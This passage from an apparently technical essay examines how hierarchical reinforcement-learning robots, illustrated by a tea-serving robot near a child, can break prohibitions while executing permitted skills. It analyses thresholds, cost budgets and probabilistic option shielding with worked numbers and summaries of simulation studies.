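For many learned controllers it is nearly always false, because they are random by design. The network computes a mean command $\mu(s)$ and adds Gaussian noise, which lets the agent try out new behaviour during training. If a command consists of $d$ numbers and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in each, the probability density of a command $a$ is

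$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{(2\pi\sigma^2)^{d/2}} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert a - \mu(s)\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

An exponential is never zero, so every command has positive density in every state. The density of a finite sequence of commands is the product of its members' densities, so it is also positive.

Suppose that some sequence of commands would take the tea over the child before the option terminates. Slightly different commands would do so too, since the rule covers a whole region around the child. The rule-breaking sequences therefore form a set with positive volume, and the controller has a positive probability of producing one of them, so free-choice permission fails. Better training doesn't help, because the argument holds for any mean $\mu$. Nor does restricting commands to a fixed range, if some rule-breaking sequence lies within it. The permission holds only where no available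 sequence of commands could break the rule, for example when the child is behind a locked door.

Weak permission fails in the opposite way. Some sequence of commands with positive density takes the cup round the sofa, so the skill is weakly permitted. This holds for any mean, so even a controller trained to aim for the child is weakly permitted.

Suppose the robot's sideways distance from the child at the closest point of the trip is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 cm. Three controllers aim to pass at different distances.

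| Aims to pass at | Chance of coming within 30 cm | Weakly permitted? | Free-choice permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 cm | about 1 in a billion | yes | no |
| 40 cm | about 2.3% | yes | no |
| 20 cm | about 97.7% | yes | no |

The first controller should be treated differently from the third, but neither notion distinguishes them. Changing the definition of "forbidden" does not solve this. The abstract of *Alternative Reductions for Dynamic Deontic Logics* considers two definitions, one that forbids an action if every execution leads to a violation and one that forbids it if at least one does. It finds that both have implausible consequences. Under the path reading, the first definition would forbid none of these controllers and the second would forbid all three.

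An engineer can switch off the noise after training so that the robot outputs the mean command every time. But the wheels may still slip, and the child may still crawl towards the robot. Unless someone can put firm limits on such events, the set of possible runs will still include a bad one.

### What a threshold changes

The obvious remedy is to ask how likely the bad runs are. Let $p_o(s)$ be the leakage probability, the chance that option $o$, started in state $s$, includes at least one forbidden step:

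$$p_o(s) = \Pr\big(\text{some } (s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \text{ with } t < T_o \text{ is red} \mid s_0 = s,\ o\big).$$

The owners choose a small number $\delta$ and permit the skill in $s$ only if $p_o(s) \le \delta$. With $\delta = 0.001$, they permit the controller that aims to pass at 60 cm but not the other two. Estimating $p_o(s)$ for a real controller is a separate and difficult problem.

Csirmaz, in *Multi-level permission*, adds degrees of permission to van der Meyden's logic. Each transition has a confidence, which can be thought of as a percentage, and a sequence has the lowest confidence of any of its transitions. If each of 1,000 steps has a confidence of 0.999, so does the whole sequence. This rule is reasonable for degrees of approval but wrong for the probability of an accident. If each step independently has a 0.999 probability of avoiding an accident, the whole run avoids one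 with probability $0.999^{1000}$, or about 0.37.

Because risks accumulate in this way, the total risk that a threshold allows depends on how the designer divides the behaviour into options. The path reading alone did not depend on this division. If one trip is a single option, the owners accept a risk of up to 0.001. If the designer splits the trip into ten options and applies the same threshold to each, the owners accept a risk of nearly 0.01 for the same trip. The risk also grows with use. A robot that makes three trips a day, each with a leakage probability of exactly 0.001, has about a two-in-three chance of breaking the rule at least once in a year.

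A threshold is still stricter than a penalty in the reward, because no amount of reward makes a skill available once its risk is above $\delta$. But below $\delta$, the agent has no incentive to reduce the risk further. If a quick route has a leakage probability of 0.0009 and a slower one has almost none, an agent rewarded for speed will take the quick route every time.

The robot can now comply with the threshold and break the prohibition in the same run. Suppose it selects a skill with a leakage probability of 0.0005, which the threshold allows, and this time the tea spills on the child. If the threshold has replaced the prohibition, nothing wrong has happened, which few owners would accept. It seems better to keep both, with the prohibition applying to what the robot does and the threshold applying to what the high-level policy may select. The threshold then works like a standard of care.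 A driver who takes every reasonable precaution may still hit a pedestrian, and the precautions affect how much we blame the driver, but they don't make the collision permitted.

### Three ways to forbid a skill

"Forbidding option $o$" can therefore mean at least three things. Most simply, the owners could forbid the robot ever to select $o$. They could also forbid it to select $o$ in certain states, which in effect shrinks the option's initiation set. A threshold on leakage probability is a rule of this kind, since it removes $o$ wherever $p_o(s)$ is above $\delta$. Or they could forbid the robot to execute $o$ in a certain way, which leaves the initiation set unchanged and restricts the steps the robot takes while running the option.

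Suppose the child is at school on Monday and sitting beside the sofa on Tuesday, and the robot could reach the table by going round the sofa. If the owners forbid the skill outright, they get no tea on either day. If they forbid it whenever the child is in the room, they get tea on Monday only, and the rule fails if the child walks in after the robot has set off. If they forbid only carrying the cup over the child, they can have tea on both days, with a detour on Tuesday.

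The owners meant the last of these, but the high-level policy can't follow it by itself. It can follow the other two because they concern which skill to start and when. A rule about how a skill is carried out has to constrain the controller, or something has to watch the run and interrupt it.

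## How can a permitted skill carry out a forbidden act?

The serving robot can break the rule about hot drinks even when its high-level policy follows every rule about which skill to start. For example, it might carry hot tea over the child while running "carry the cup to the table". Leakage occurs when the low-level controller performs a forbidden act like this while executing a permitted option.

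Let $\mathcal{O}^+_s$ be the set of options that the owners permit in state $s$. A run of option $o$ that starts in $s_0$ and lasts $T_o$ steps leaks if

$$o \in \mathcal{O}^+_{s_0} \quad \text{and} \quad (s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \text{ is red for some } t < T_o.$$

The first condition excludes cases where the high-level policy selects a skill that the owners have forbidden. The second follows the path reading, so one red step is enough to meet it. The leakage probability $p_o(s)$ is the chance of meeting the second condition. It equals one minus the option's safety, as defined in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*.

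A run can leak without any fault in the controller, for example if the child crawls under the arm too late for the robot to stop. The same controller might therefore have a leakage probability of zero in an empty flat and 0.2 when the family is at home. An engineer who tests it only in the empty flat can't estimate the second figure.

### What the option model leaves out

Because the option model leaves out the path, a planner may be unable to tell a skill that leaks from one that doesn't. Suppose the robot has two skills for getting the cup to the table. One drives it 8 metres round the sofa at 0.4 metres per second. The other drives it 6 metres straight across the room at 0.3 metres per second, carrying the tea over the child. Both skills take 20 seconds, or 1,000 commands, and always end in the same state. The only reward is 1 for a delivered cup. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the model's expected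 reward and its entry for "delivered" are each about 0.37 for both skills.

Two options with the same expected reward $r^o_s$ and the same end-state entries $p^o_{ss'}$ get the same score for every value function $V$, so neither a longer search nor a more accurate $V$ can distinguish them. A high-level policy that learns by trial and error has much the same limitation if its only feedback on a run is the total reward and the final state.

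A designer can subtract a penalty for each breach from the reward, but the model then combines the penalty with everything else that affects the reward. If each step has a reward of −1 and there is no discounting, a 20-step skill that never breaks the rule has an expected reward of −20. A 12-step skill that breaks it one time in five, with a penalty of 40 for each breach, has an expected reward of −12 − 0.2 × 40, which is also −20. The planner again has no reason to prefer either skill.

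### Route, manner and side effect

The cup can go wrong in at least three ways, and they differ in what someone would have to measure to notice.

The example used so far, in which the tea passes over the child, is leakage by route. Detecting it requires knowing the positions of the cup and the people.

In leakage by manner, every position the robot passes through is acceptable, but its speed or force breaches the norm. For example, the robot goes around the sofa and stays well clear of everyone, but it swings its arm so fast that the tea spills, or it bangs the cup down beside someone's hand. Checking a record of only its positions, one at a time, would not reveal the breach.

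In leakage by side effect, the forbidden act involves something other than the cup. The robot keeps the tea level and far from everyone, but its elbow knocks a vase off the shelf. Side effects are the hardest kind of leakage to list in advance, because they may involve any object in the room.

All three have counterparts in the tasks that *SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses to test simulated robot arms. In one task the arm must carry a dumbbell without passing too close to a pair of glasses. In another it can drop an orange onto a plate from so high that the orange bounces off. In a third, an apple can knock over a stack of cans on its way to the bin. *SafeStage* scores task completion separately from safety. For the 40 tasks about what happens during execution, a run counts as a violation if the safety condition fails at any step, which is the path reading.

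Four robot policies attempted each task 30 times. In the execution tasks they reached the goal in 34.8% of attempts, and in about half of those successes (17.7% of all attempts) they broke the safety condition while doing so. Over all 97 tasks, which also cover hazards present at the start and hazards left behind at the end, 70.8% of the successful attempts were unsafe. Every task had a direct but unsafe solution by design, so these rates are a poor guide to how often ordinary chores go wrong. But they show that a "completed" entry in a robot's log is weak evidence that the robot acted safely.

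### Why a planner favours the skills that leak

Even if only a few skills on the list are leaky, the robot may use them often. Its planner favors short routes, and a route through a forbidden zone is often shorter than one around it.

Suppose a direct route takes 12 steps and enters the forbidden zone with probability $p$. A detour takes 20 steps and never enters it. Each step costs 1 and a breach costs $c$. The expected cost of the direct route is $12 + pc$ and that of the detour is 20, so the planner takes the direct route whenever

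$$pc < 8.$$

At $p = 0.2$, it does so for any penalty below 40. When the breach is rarer, it takes a larger penalty to change its choice.

| Chance of a breach on the direct route | Penalty needed before the planner takes the detour |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | more than 40 |
| 0.05 | more than 160 |
| 0.01 | more than 800 |
| 0.001 | more than 8,000 |

The planner's choice is correct given the designer's penalty of $c = 30$. That penalty makes one breach as bad as 30 extra steps, so a one-in-five risk of a breach is as bad as six extra steps, which is fewer than the eight saved.

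The effect on the overall rate of breaches can be large. If the high-level policy picks skill $o$ with probability $\Pi(o \mid s)$, the chance that its next run leaks is $\sum_o \Pi(o \mid s)\, p_o(s)$, the average leak rate weighted by how often it picks each skill. Suppose there are ten skills for reaching the table, nine of them clean detours and one a direct route with $p = 0.2$. If the planner picked among them uniformly at random, 2% of runs would leak. A planner facing a penalty below 40 takes the direct route every time, so 20% of its runs leak. An engineer who audited the ten skills evenly would underestimate that planner's leak rate by a factor of ten.

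These numbers are invented, but the layout is plausible. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* uses a driving map where, during school hours, pedestrians occupy the shortest path to the goal and the best safe path is a long detour.

Something similar can happen without a planner. In *SafeManip*, Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026) counted how many times seven robot policies violated temporal rules, such as keeping a stable grip until release, per occasion on which a rule applied. For most groups of kitchen tasks, successful attempts were safer than average. For plating and serving, they were less safe, with about 0.10 violations per occasion against about 0.06 over all attempts. Huang and colleagues interpret this as robots reaching the goal through unsafe contact. If they are right, a training method that reinforces whatever succeeds at plating will also reinforce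 the unsafe contact.

The natural response is to raise $c$, but choosing the right penalty requires knowing roughly how small $p$ is. If every way of reaching the table carries some small risk, too large a penalty makes "wait" the best skill and nobody gets any tea. A bigger penalty also doesn't reliably help a system that has to learn its behaviour. In *HMARL-CBF*, Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues (2025) trained simulated cars to get through a bottleneck using four standard methods, then multiplied the safety penalties by 5 and by 10. They found no consistent trend in the share of cars that arrived without crashing or leaving the road. With one method, that share rose from 9% to 58%, then fell to 18%. With another, it fell slightly at each increase, from 75% to 72% to 66%.

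A permitted skill that carries out a forbidden act in 1% of runs has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 independent runs, since $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$. *Safe Policy Exploration Improvement via Subgoals* (Angulo, Gorbov and colleagues, 2024) reported an average collision rate of 3% for simulated robots trained using safe intermediate goals. At that rate, the chance of at least one collision in 100 independent runs is 95%.

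Runs in one household are unlikely to be independent, though, because the sofa stays where it is and the child tends to sit in the same place. In the extreme case, the skill leaks on every run in one household out of a hundred and never in the other 99. The chance that a given household sees any breach in 100 runs then drops from 63% to 1%, but the affected household gets a hundred breaches. The average leakage rate is still 1%, so a household can't tell from it whether it faces a small risk on every run or a breach on every run.

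### Safe places to go and unsafe ways of getting there

The most direct experimental evidence on leakage comes from Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov (2026), in *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. They trained simulated robots with safety measures at both levels of the hierarchy, then removed them from one level at a time.

In their method, ITES, the high-level policy sets a subgoal, such as a point on the floor, and the low-level controller heads for it. In the longer tasks, the policy sets a new subgoal every 20 steps. ITES has no list of named skills, but each subgoal is in effect a skill of the form "go to point $x$". The controller's reward at each step is minus its distance from the subgoal, so without further measures it learns to get close as fast as it can, whatever lies in between.

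ITES adds two learned models. A cost model estimates the probability that a state is safe, and a world model predicts the next state from the current state and action. The high-level policy is trained to favour subgoals that the cost model rates as safe. For the controller, the world model predicts where its actions would lead after a random number of steps from 1 to 19, which is the "imagining" in the title. Training then favours controllers whose predicted states the cost model rates as safe.

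Gorbov and colleagues found that rating the subgoals was not enough, because the high-level policy could learn to pick points in safe regions that the controller couldn't feasibly reach, such as a point behind an obstacle. In the flat, the corner beyond the child may be two metres from anyone, but if the only way there leads past the child, no safe path reaches it. Testing only whether the subgoal is a safe place to be repeats the end-state reading, every 20 steps instead of once a trip. Shorter skills leave less room for leakage, because the robot can't get far in 20 steps, but they eliminate it only when each skill lasts a single step and is therefore a primitive action. Gorbov and colleagues therefore gave the high-level policy a second estimate, of the total cost to expect from choosing a subgoal until the end of the episode.

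The tests of ITES covered three long tasks, with five training runs for each. In two of them, a simulated walking robot with eight joints, called an ant, has to find its way through a maze shaped like a C or a W. The ant can sense its own position and movements but not the walls, and every step it spends within a set distance of a wall counts as unsafe. In the third task, an arm with seven joints pushes an object to a target, and every step the object spends in a hazardous area counts as unsafe. Each task has a budget, which is a limit on the expected number of unsafe steps per episode.

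| Task | Longest episode | Budget | Unsafe steps per episode | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-shaped maze | 500 steps | 25 | 15.2 ± 17.3 | 88% |
| W-shaped maze | 500 steps | 200 | 183 ± 16.5 | 35% |
| Pushing | 100 steps | 25 | 12.8 ± 0.9 | 42% |

The hierarchy helped. In the C-shaped maze, three methods with only one level of policy stayed within the budget but never reached the goal. Gorbov and colleagues attribute their few unsafe steps mainly to robots that stood still. The most successful single-level method reached the goal in 38% of episodes and averaged 84 unsafe steps.

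The comparison relevant to leakage tested three versions of ITES in the C-shaped maze. One had safe subgoals but no safety measure in the controller, another had the safety measure but not the safe subgoals, and the third, the full method, had both. Safe subgoals substantially reduced the number of unsafe steps, which supports placing norms at the high level. Adding safety to the controller made the number lower still and less variable. Gorbov and colleagues attribute the greater variation with safe subgoals alone to the robot's ability to break the constraint while travelling to a safe subgoal. Elsewhere they give the example of a mobile robot that accelerates too hard on the way, which is leakage by manner.

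The explanation fits the result. A controller with no safety measure heads almost straight for its subgoal, so its cost depends on what lies in the way. Some trips will have no unsafe steps and others many. But a difference in variance over five training runs is modest evidence, and the experiment measured total cost without separating unsafe steps on the way to safe subgoals from other unsafe steps. Some of the subgoals may themselves have been unsafe. After its initial training on 30,000 random steps, the cost model detected only 20–30% of the hazardous states, and it took about 500,000 steps to perform well. Such errors can't easily explain the whole difference, however, because the full method also used a cost model, and the two versions differed only in whether the controller had its own safety measure.

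Even the full method averages 15 unsafe steps per episode in that maze. One likely reason is that the controller's training rates one randomly chosen future state at a time, so it improves the average safety of a stretch of behaviour. A stretch with one unsafe state out of 19 scores about 95% on that measure but still breaches a prohibition.

### Is the fault in the choice or in the execution?

Ahmad and colleagues, who tested the penalties in the bottleneck, also ran a larger comparison with their own hierarchical system. In each simulated car, a high-level policy chooses among driving skills, and a controller carries out the chosen skill. At every step, the controller follows safety constraints that keep the car on the road and away from other cars. The team disabled parts of the system and measured the share of cars that reached their destination without crashing or leaving the road.

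| Scene | Full system | Skills chosen at random | Road-edge constraint off half the time | Controller without safety constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0 |
| Intersection | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| Roundabout | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Bottleneck | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Tollgate | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0 |

The results in the last column are dramatic but hard to interpret, because Ahmad and colleagues removed the constraints by swapping in a different kind of controller, which may also have been worse at driving. The column before it is easier to interpret, because the high-level policy and the type of controller stay the same and the only change is that one rule is switched off at random, half the time. In four of the five scenes, that hurt performance more than choosing every skill at random. So a sensible choice of skills did not make up for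 a controller that was sometimes free to leave the road. The choice of skills still mattered, since choosing at random reduced successes by about a third in the roundabout and the bottleneck.

In *SENTINEL*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the same division in simulated household robots controlled by general-purpose AI models. Before a robot moved, they checked the model's plan, a list of milestones, against safety rules. They then had the model turn the milestones into detailed actions, ran those in a simulator and checked the results. Some hazards appeared only at this later stage, such as a phone left where it could get wet or a lit candle too close to paper.

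Claude Sonnet 4 produced safe plans in 91.2% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 89.9%. In execution, GPT-5.5 was safe 67.3% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 only 26.9%. Zhan and colleagues used 91 tasks for the plans and a wider set for the executions, so the drop between stages does not measure leakage. The two models can still be fairly compared at each stage. Someone choosing between them by their plans would have slightly preferred Claude Sonnet 4, which was far less safe in execution.

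### What a cost budget allows

By the standard that Gorbov and colleagues use, ITES satisfies its safety constraint in all three tasks. The standard comes from constrained reinforcement learning, where each step has a cost $c(s_t, a_t)$, here 1 for an unsafe step and 0 otherwise, and the agent seeks as much reward as it can get subject to

$$E\Big[\sum_t c(s_t, a_t)\Big] \le d.$$

In the W-shaped maze, the budget $d$ is 200, and ITES stays within it with an average of 183 unsafe steps, more than a third of an episode that runs to the full 500 steps. Comparing this budget with a prohibition is a little unfair, because the unsafe zone is a margin beside the wall. A robot that enters it hurts nobody, so a budget may be sensible there. But if the zone were the space above a child's head, a robot that took 183 unsafe steps would have broken the rule.

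The size of the budget is also questionable, because the same robot, under the same rule about walls, is allowed 25 unsafe steps in one maze and 200 in the other. *SB-TRPO* (2025) objects to positive budgets because they permit some violations and because the budget a method needs in order to learn anything varies greatly from task to task. Engineers therefore tune the budget until training works, when they should set it by how many violations are acceptable.

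The budget limits the average cost over episodes, so a single episode can exceed it. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of a policy with no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, within a budget of 25. When they evaluated five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks with that budget, the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Most of the algorithms also exceeded the budget on average, but one met it, with a mean cost of 19, and still averaged 139 in its worst tenth.

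A milder case probably occurred in the C-shaped maze, although ITES's average of 15.2 unsafe steps there is within the budget of 25. The reported spread is 17.3. If that is the standard deviation over the five training runs, at least one run must have averaged more than 25, because five numbers between 0 and 25 with a mean of 15.2 have a standard deviation of at most about 14.

A budget also counts the wrong thing, steps rather than breaches. Suppose the robot takes 40 commands to carry the tea over one child at walking pace. At twice the speed it takes 20, so it could pass over two children in 40 commands. The owners would count two breaches instead of one, and the tea would be more likely to spill. An agent trying to use less of its budget therefore has a reason to hurry through the forbidden zone, which replaces leakage by route with leakage by manner.

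Spreading the budget over the episode doesn't turn it into a rule about acts. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a policy can meet its budget in expectation and still take isolated unsafe actions. It proposes a limit on the cost of each action, recalculated from the budget and the time remaining. This prevents some of those actions. But whether the robot may take a given step then depends partly on the cost it has already accumulated, whereas a rule against driving on the wrong side of the road applies no matter how long the driver has kept to the correct side.

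One way to bring the mathematics closer to a prohibition is to replace the sum with a requirement that the lowest safety value along the path stay above a limit. A single bad step then fails the whole run, however good the other steps are. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (2025) used a constraint of this form and found that its method performed markedly worse on tasks with safety rules when an ordinary sum of costs replaced the constraint.

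The other way is to shrink the budget. With $d = 0$ the constraint is exact, because a cost that is never negative can average zero only if it is zero with probability one. *SB-TRPO* recommends this for hard safety rules, though a controller with Gaussian noise can rarely achieve it. A budget between zero and one still limits the leakage probability. Every run that leaks has at least one unsafe step, so the chance of a leak is at most the expected number of unsafe steps. A budget above one gives no such limit, and a budget of 25 is compatible with a breach in every episode. To guarantee the owners' threshold of 0.001 for a trip with the cup, the budget for that trip would have to be 0.001 unsafe steps.

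## Can a skill be ruled out by predicting how it will be executed?

A limit on leakage probability is useful only if that probability can be estimated before the skill starts. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari et al.) proposes a way to learn this estimate. Its method, Probabilistic Option Shielding (POS), estimates how likely each option is to run from start to finish without an unsafe step, then makes the high-level policy less likely to choose options with low estimates.

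A shield blocks or changes an agent's unsafe choices before they take effect. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard kind, which engineers compute from a model of the environment. They can't do this when safety depends on where a child will crawl next, because nobody has a model of that. POS needs only rules for judging one step at a time and a record of what happened when options ran.

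### Scoring one step

The rules take the form used in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023), which writes them in ProbLog, a logic programming language in which facts can have probabilities. In the paper's example, a car's sensor readings give a 0.8 chance of an obstacle ahead, and under one rule, accelerating towards an obstacle has a 0.9 chance of causing a crash. The probability that accelerating is safe is therefore $1 - 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.28$. We write $P(\text{safe} \mid s, a)$ for the probability, as computed by the program, that primitive action $a$ is safe in state $s$.

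A programmer can extend the rules to cover several steps, but the sensor readings and time needed grow quickly. When Yang and colleagues tried this in a game like Pac-Man, checking one step ahead took 4 sensor readings and 0.01 seconds, while checking four steps ahead took 40 readings and 27 seconds. Checking an option that lasts 1,000 steps this way is infeasible.

### Scoring a whole run

Ascari and colleagues define the safety of an option as the expected product of the safety of its steps:

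$$P(\text{safe} \mid s, o) = E\left[\prod_{t=0}^{T_o-1} P(\text{safe} \mid s_t, a_t)\right].$$

The expectation averages over all runs the controller and the environment could produce from $s$. If an option always takes 20 steps and each is safe with probability 0.99, its safety is $0.99^{20}$, or about 0.82. This measure is a probabilistic version of the path reading. A single step with a safety of 0 makes the product 0, however well the run ends.

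Nobody needs to list the possible runs, because the same quantity satisfies a recursive equation:

$$P(\text{safe} \mid s, o) = E\Big[P(\text{safe} \mid s, a)\big(\beta_o(s') + (1 - \beta_o(s'))\,P(\text{safe} \mid s', o)\big)\Big].$$

Here $a$ is the controller's next action and $s'$ is the state it leads to. If the option stops in $s'$, no later step can go wrong, so the score is the safety of that one step. If it continues, the score is that safety multiplied by the safety of the rest of the run. In the 20-step example, an option scores 0.99 with one step left, about 0.98 with two, and 0.82 with all 20.

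The method assumes that the option always ends within some fixed number of steps $N$, wherever it starts. Under this assumption, Ascari and colleagues prove that the recursive equation has exactly one solution, and that repeatedly applying the right-hand side to any initial guess reaches that solution in at most $N$ rounds. Each round pushes the guess one step further into the future, and every run has ended by step $N$, so after $N$ rounds the guess no longer affects the result.

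Without the assumption, the equation can have many solutions. Suppose the robot waits for the child to leave, the child never does, and every step of waiting is perfectly safe. The equation then only requires the skill's safety to equal itself, so 0.3 and 1 both satisfy it. A time limit on each skill solves the problem.

### Learning the score

The calculation in the theorem requires the probability of every transition, which the robot's owners don't have. POS therefore trains a safety critic, a table or neural network that holds an estimate $\hat{P}(\text{safe} \mid s, o)$ for each state and option. After each observed step, the algorithm computes a target,

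$$y_t = P(\text{safe} \mid s_t, a_t)\big[\beta_o(s_{t+1}) + (1 - \beta_o(s_{t+1}))\,\hat{P}(\text{safe} \mid s_{t+1}, o)\big],$$

and moves the old estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards it. Suppose the estimate for the present state is 0.5, the step is safe with probability 0.99, and the option continues into a state with an estimate of 0.9. The target is 0.891. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the estimate rises from 0.5 to about 0.54. This is temporal-difference learning, which corrects each estimate using the next one instead of waiting for the run to end. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a neural network trained this way will reach the right answer.

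Once an option is running, its safety depends on the controller and the environment, not on how the high-level policy chooses among options. Engineers can therefore train the critic in advance on data from any high-level policy, or online while the high-level policy is learning.

This also helps with rules that the owners add later. If the stored data include the sensor readings needed to check a new rule, an engineer can rescore the old steps under it and retrain the critic without new runs.

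Critics that learn only from recorded accidents lack this advantage. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) trained a critic to estimate the chance of future failure after a single action. *Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning* (Zhang and Guo, 2025) trained one for ten-step skills, using demonstrations that included some safety violations. Its planner samples 512 candidate skills, keeps the 64 with the lowest predicted risk, and repeats this six times with new samples similar to the ones it kept. The violations in its simulations were a robot toppling or hitting its head on the ground. A simulator can detect these without a rule, but someone would have to label examples of tea passing over a child.

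### From a score to a choice

POS uses the scores to reweight the high-level policy $\Pi$:

$$\Pi^+(o \mid s) = \frac{P(\text{safe} \mid s, o)\,\Pi(o \mid s)}{\sum_{o'} P(\text{safe} \mid s, o')\,\Pi(o' \mid s)}.$$

Suppose the policy is equally likely to choose a detour with a safety of 0.95 or a direct route with a safety of 0.10. Weighting each choice by its safety changes the probabilities to $0.95/1.05 \approx 0.905$ and $0.10/1.05 \approx 0.095$. The chance of a violation falls from $0.5 \times 0.05 + 0.5 \times 0.90 = 0.475$ to $0.905 \times 0.05 + 0.095 \times 0.90$, or about 0.13, but the policy still chooses the direct route roughly one time in ten.

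Yang and colleagues prove that reweighting single actions this way never makes a policy less safe in any state, and the same algebra works for options. The gain in safety equals the variance of the scores divided by their mean, both weighted by the original policy. There is no gain if all the options are equally safe or equally dangerous.

A strong enough preference in the original policy can also outweigh the scores. If the original policy chooses the direct route 99% of the time, the reweighted policy still chooses it 91% of the time, and the chance of a violation is 0.83. Yang and colleagues warn that training with this kind of shield may still encourage unsafe but rewarding behaviour, so they add a separate penalty for unsafe policies. Ascari and colleagues describe only the reweighting. In their tests, a violation ends the episode and forfeits the reward, so the reward itself also discourages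 violations. It would not do so for a serving robot that is rewarded whenever the cup arrives.

### Tests on a simulated city grid

Ascari and colleagues ran their experiments in LogiCity, a city simulator that lets users set the logical rules (*LogiCity*, 2024). The agent moves on a grid from a fixed start to a fixed goal. At each step it can move one cell left, right, up or down, or stop. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. In about half the episodes it is school time, and pedestrians stand along the shortest route.

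The Large Map has 43 × 43 cells, eight pedestrians, and a military zone that is always forbidden. The zone extends to the right-hand edge, so the agent has to go round its left end, and the trip takes at least 78 moves. The Stochastic Map has 23 × 23 cells and three pedestrians, and at each step the agent has a 30% chance of repeating its last move instead of making the one it selected. An agent that turns too late may therefore slide into the pedestrians.

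The researchers wrote four options by hand, each of which drives to the next intersection in one direction. They compared POS with five other methods, all trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Two of the five chose single moves, one with no shield and one with Yang and colleagues' one-step shield. The other three chose among the four options, one with no safety measure, one with a penalty for violations, and one with a cost budget. The researchers trained each method ten times, with different random seeds, for 500,000 steps per run.

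| Map | POS compared with | Fewer violations, critic trained in advance | Fewer violations, critic trained online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | options, no safety measure | nearly all | 87% |
| Large | options, cost budget | nearly all | 83% |
| Stochastic | options, penalty | 99% | 79% |
| Stochastic | options, cost budget | 99% | 80% |
| Stochastic | single moves, one-step shield | 98% | 75% |

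POS also learned a near-optimal route to the goal on both maps. The table omits comparisons with three methods on the Large Map, the two that chose single moves and the one with a penalty. These methods had few violations there, but they never learned to reach the goal, so the comparisons are uninformative.

The tuning runs show how easily a safety measure can produce this result. On the Large Map, the agent with options solved the task without a safety measure, but earned no reward when each violation carried a penalty of just 0.1. Runs with the cost-budget settings that reliably solved the task had between 773 and 864 violations each, while runs with the strictest setting had 206 but never reached the goal. If the final runs were similar to the tuning runs, an 83% reduction would still leave about 130 violations per run while the critic learned online.

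The figures for the critic trained in advance are better, but they probably leave out violations that occurred while its training data was being collected. They count only violations from the later phase, when the policy was learning. To learn that an option runs into pedestrians, the critic needs examples in which the controller gets next to them and tries to move forward.

The Stochastic Map allows a fair comparison between shielding options and shielding single moves, because both methods reached the goal. The one-step shield checks only the neighbouring cells. An agent just below the pedestrians can select a turn, which the program rates as safe, but inertia can still carry it forward. POS can account for that risk at the previous intersection, before the agent drives up the road.

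The critic's estimate there is imperfect, however, because its only inputs are the agent's position and whether it is school time. An agent that arrived at an intersection moving up is more likely to slide into pedestrians above it than one that arrived from the side, but the critic gives both the same score.

### Rules about steps, scores for skills

The ProbLog program for the Large Map classifies a move as unsafe if it enters a cell with a pedestrian or a cell in the military zone. These two prohibitions don't mention options or intersections, so the score of the option "drive up to the next intersection" depends only on what the rules imply about the moves it would make.

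So POS discourages an option only in particular states. From the intersection below the pedestrians, the option "drive up" scores badly at school time but well outside it. In the flat, "carry the cup to the table" would score well when the child is at school and badly when the child is beside the sofa. This works like a limit on where the skill may start, but the owners don't have to list the states themselves or make eight versions of "carry" to cover three distinctions.

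This success counts against the original proposal. The owners wanted skills to serve as the acts named in their norms. In POS, no skill corresponds to the forbidden act, which appears only in the program, as a condition on a single step. An option is something the high-level policy can choose, and its score predicts whether choosing it will lead to a forbidden act. The score doesn't identify the act, since a safety of 0.3 could reflect a risk of tea over the child or of a blocked balcony door.

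### How far to trust the score

Multiplying the steps' probabilities of being safe gives the chance of a safe run only if errors at different steps are independent, given the states and actions. For the 20 steps that are each safe with probability 0.99, multiplying gives 0.82. If one sensor fault would make all of them unsafe together, the chance of a safe run is actually 0.99. If no two errors ever occur in the same run, it is 0.80. Multiplying can therefore make a skill seem far more dangerous than it is, but in this example it can't make the skill seem much safer.

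The exaggeration grows as the steps get shorter. *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2015) shows that multiplying the safety of more and more points along a fixed path drives the estimated collision risk to 1, whatever the true risk. *On The Evaluation of Collision Probability along a Path* (2023) makes the same point. Suppose the robot is unsure where the child is sitting, and each of 40 commands near the sofa has a safety of 0.99. The product is 0.67. If an engineer doubles the command rate to give 80 commands, the product falls to 0.45, although the robot moves as before.

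The LogiCity experiments could not reveal this problem. Ascari and colleagues assumed noise-free sensors and correct rules, so the program gave every move a safety of 0 or 1. The product of these values is then 0 if any move is unsafe and 1 otherwise, whether or not the steps are independent.

Studies of single-step shields provide some evidence about noisy sensors. With sensors that were more than 99% accurate, Yang and colleagues' shield had 24.5% fewer violations than one that rounded each reading to yes or no. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025), the perception component outputs a set of possible states that contains the true state with a probability the user chooses, and the shield restricts the agent's actions based on that set. Neither result shows how sensor errors would accumulate over a long option.

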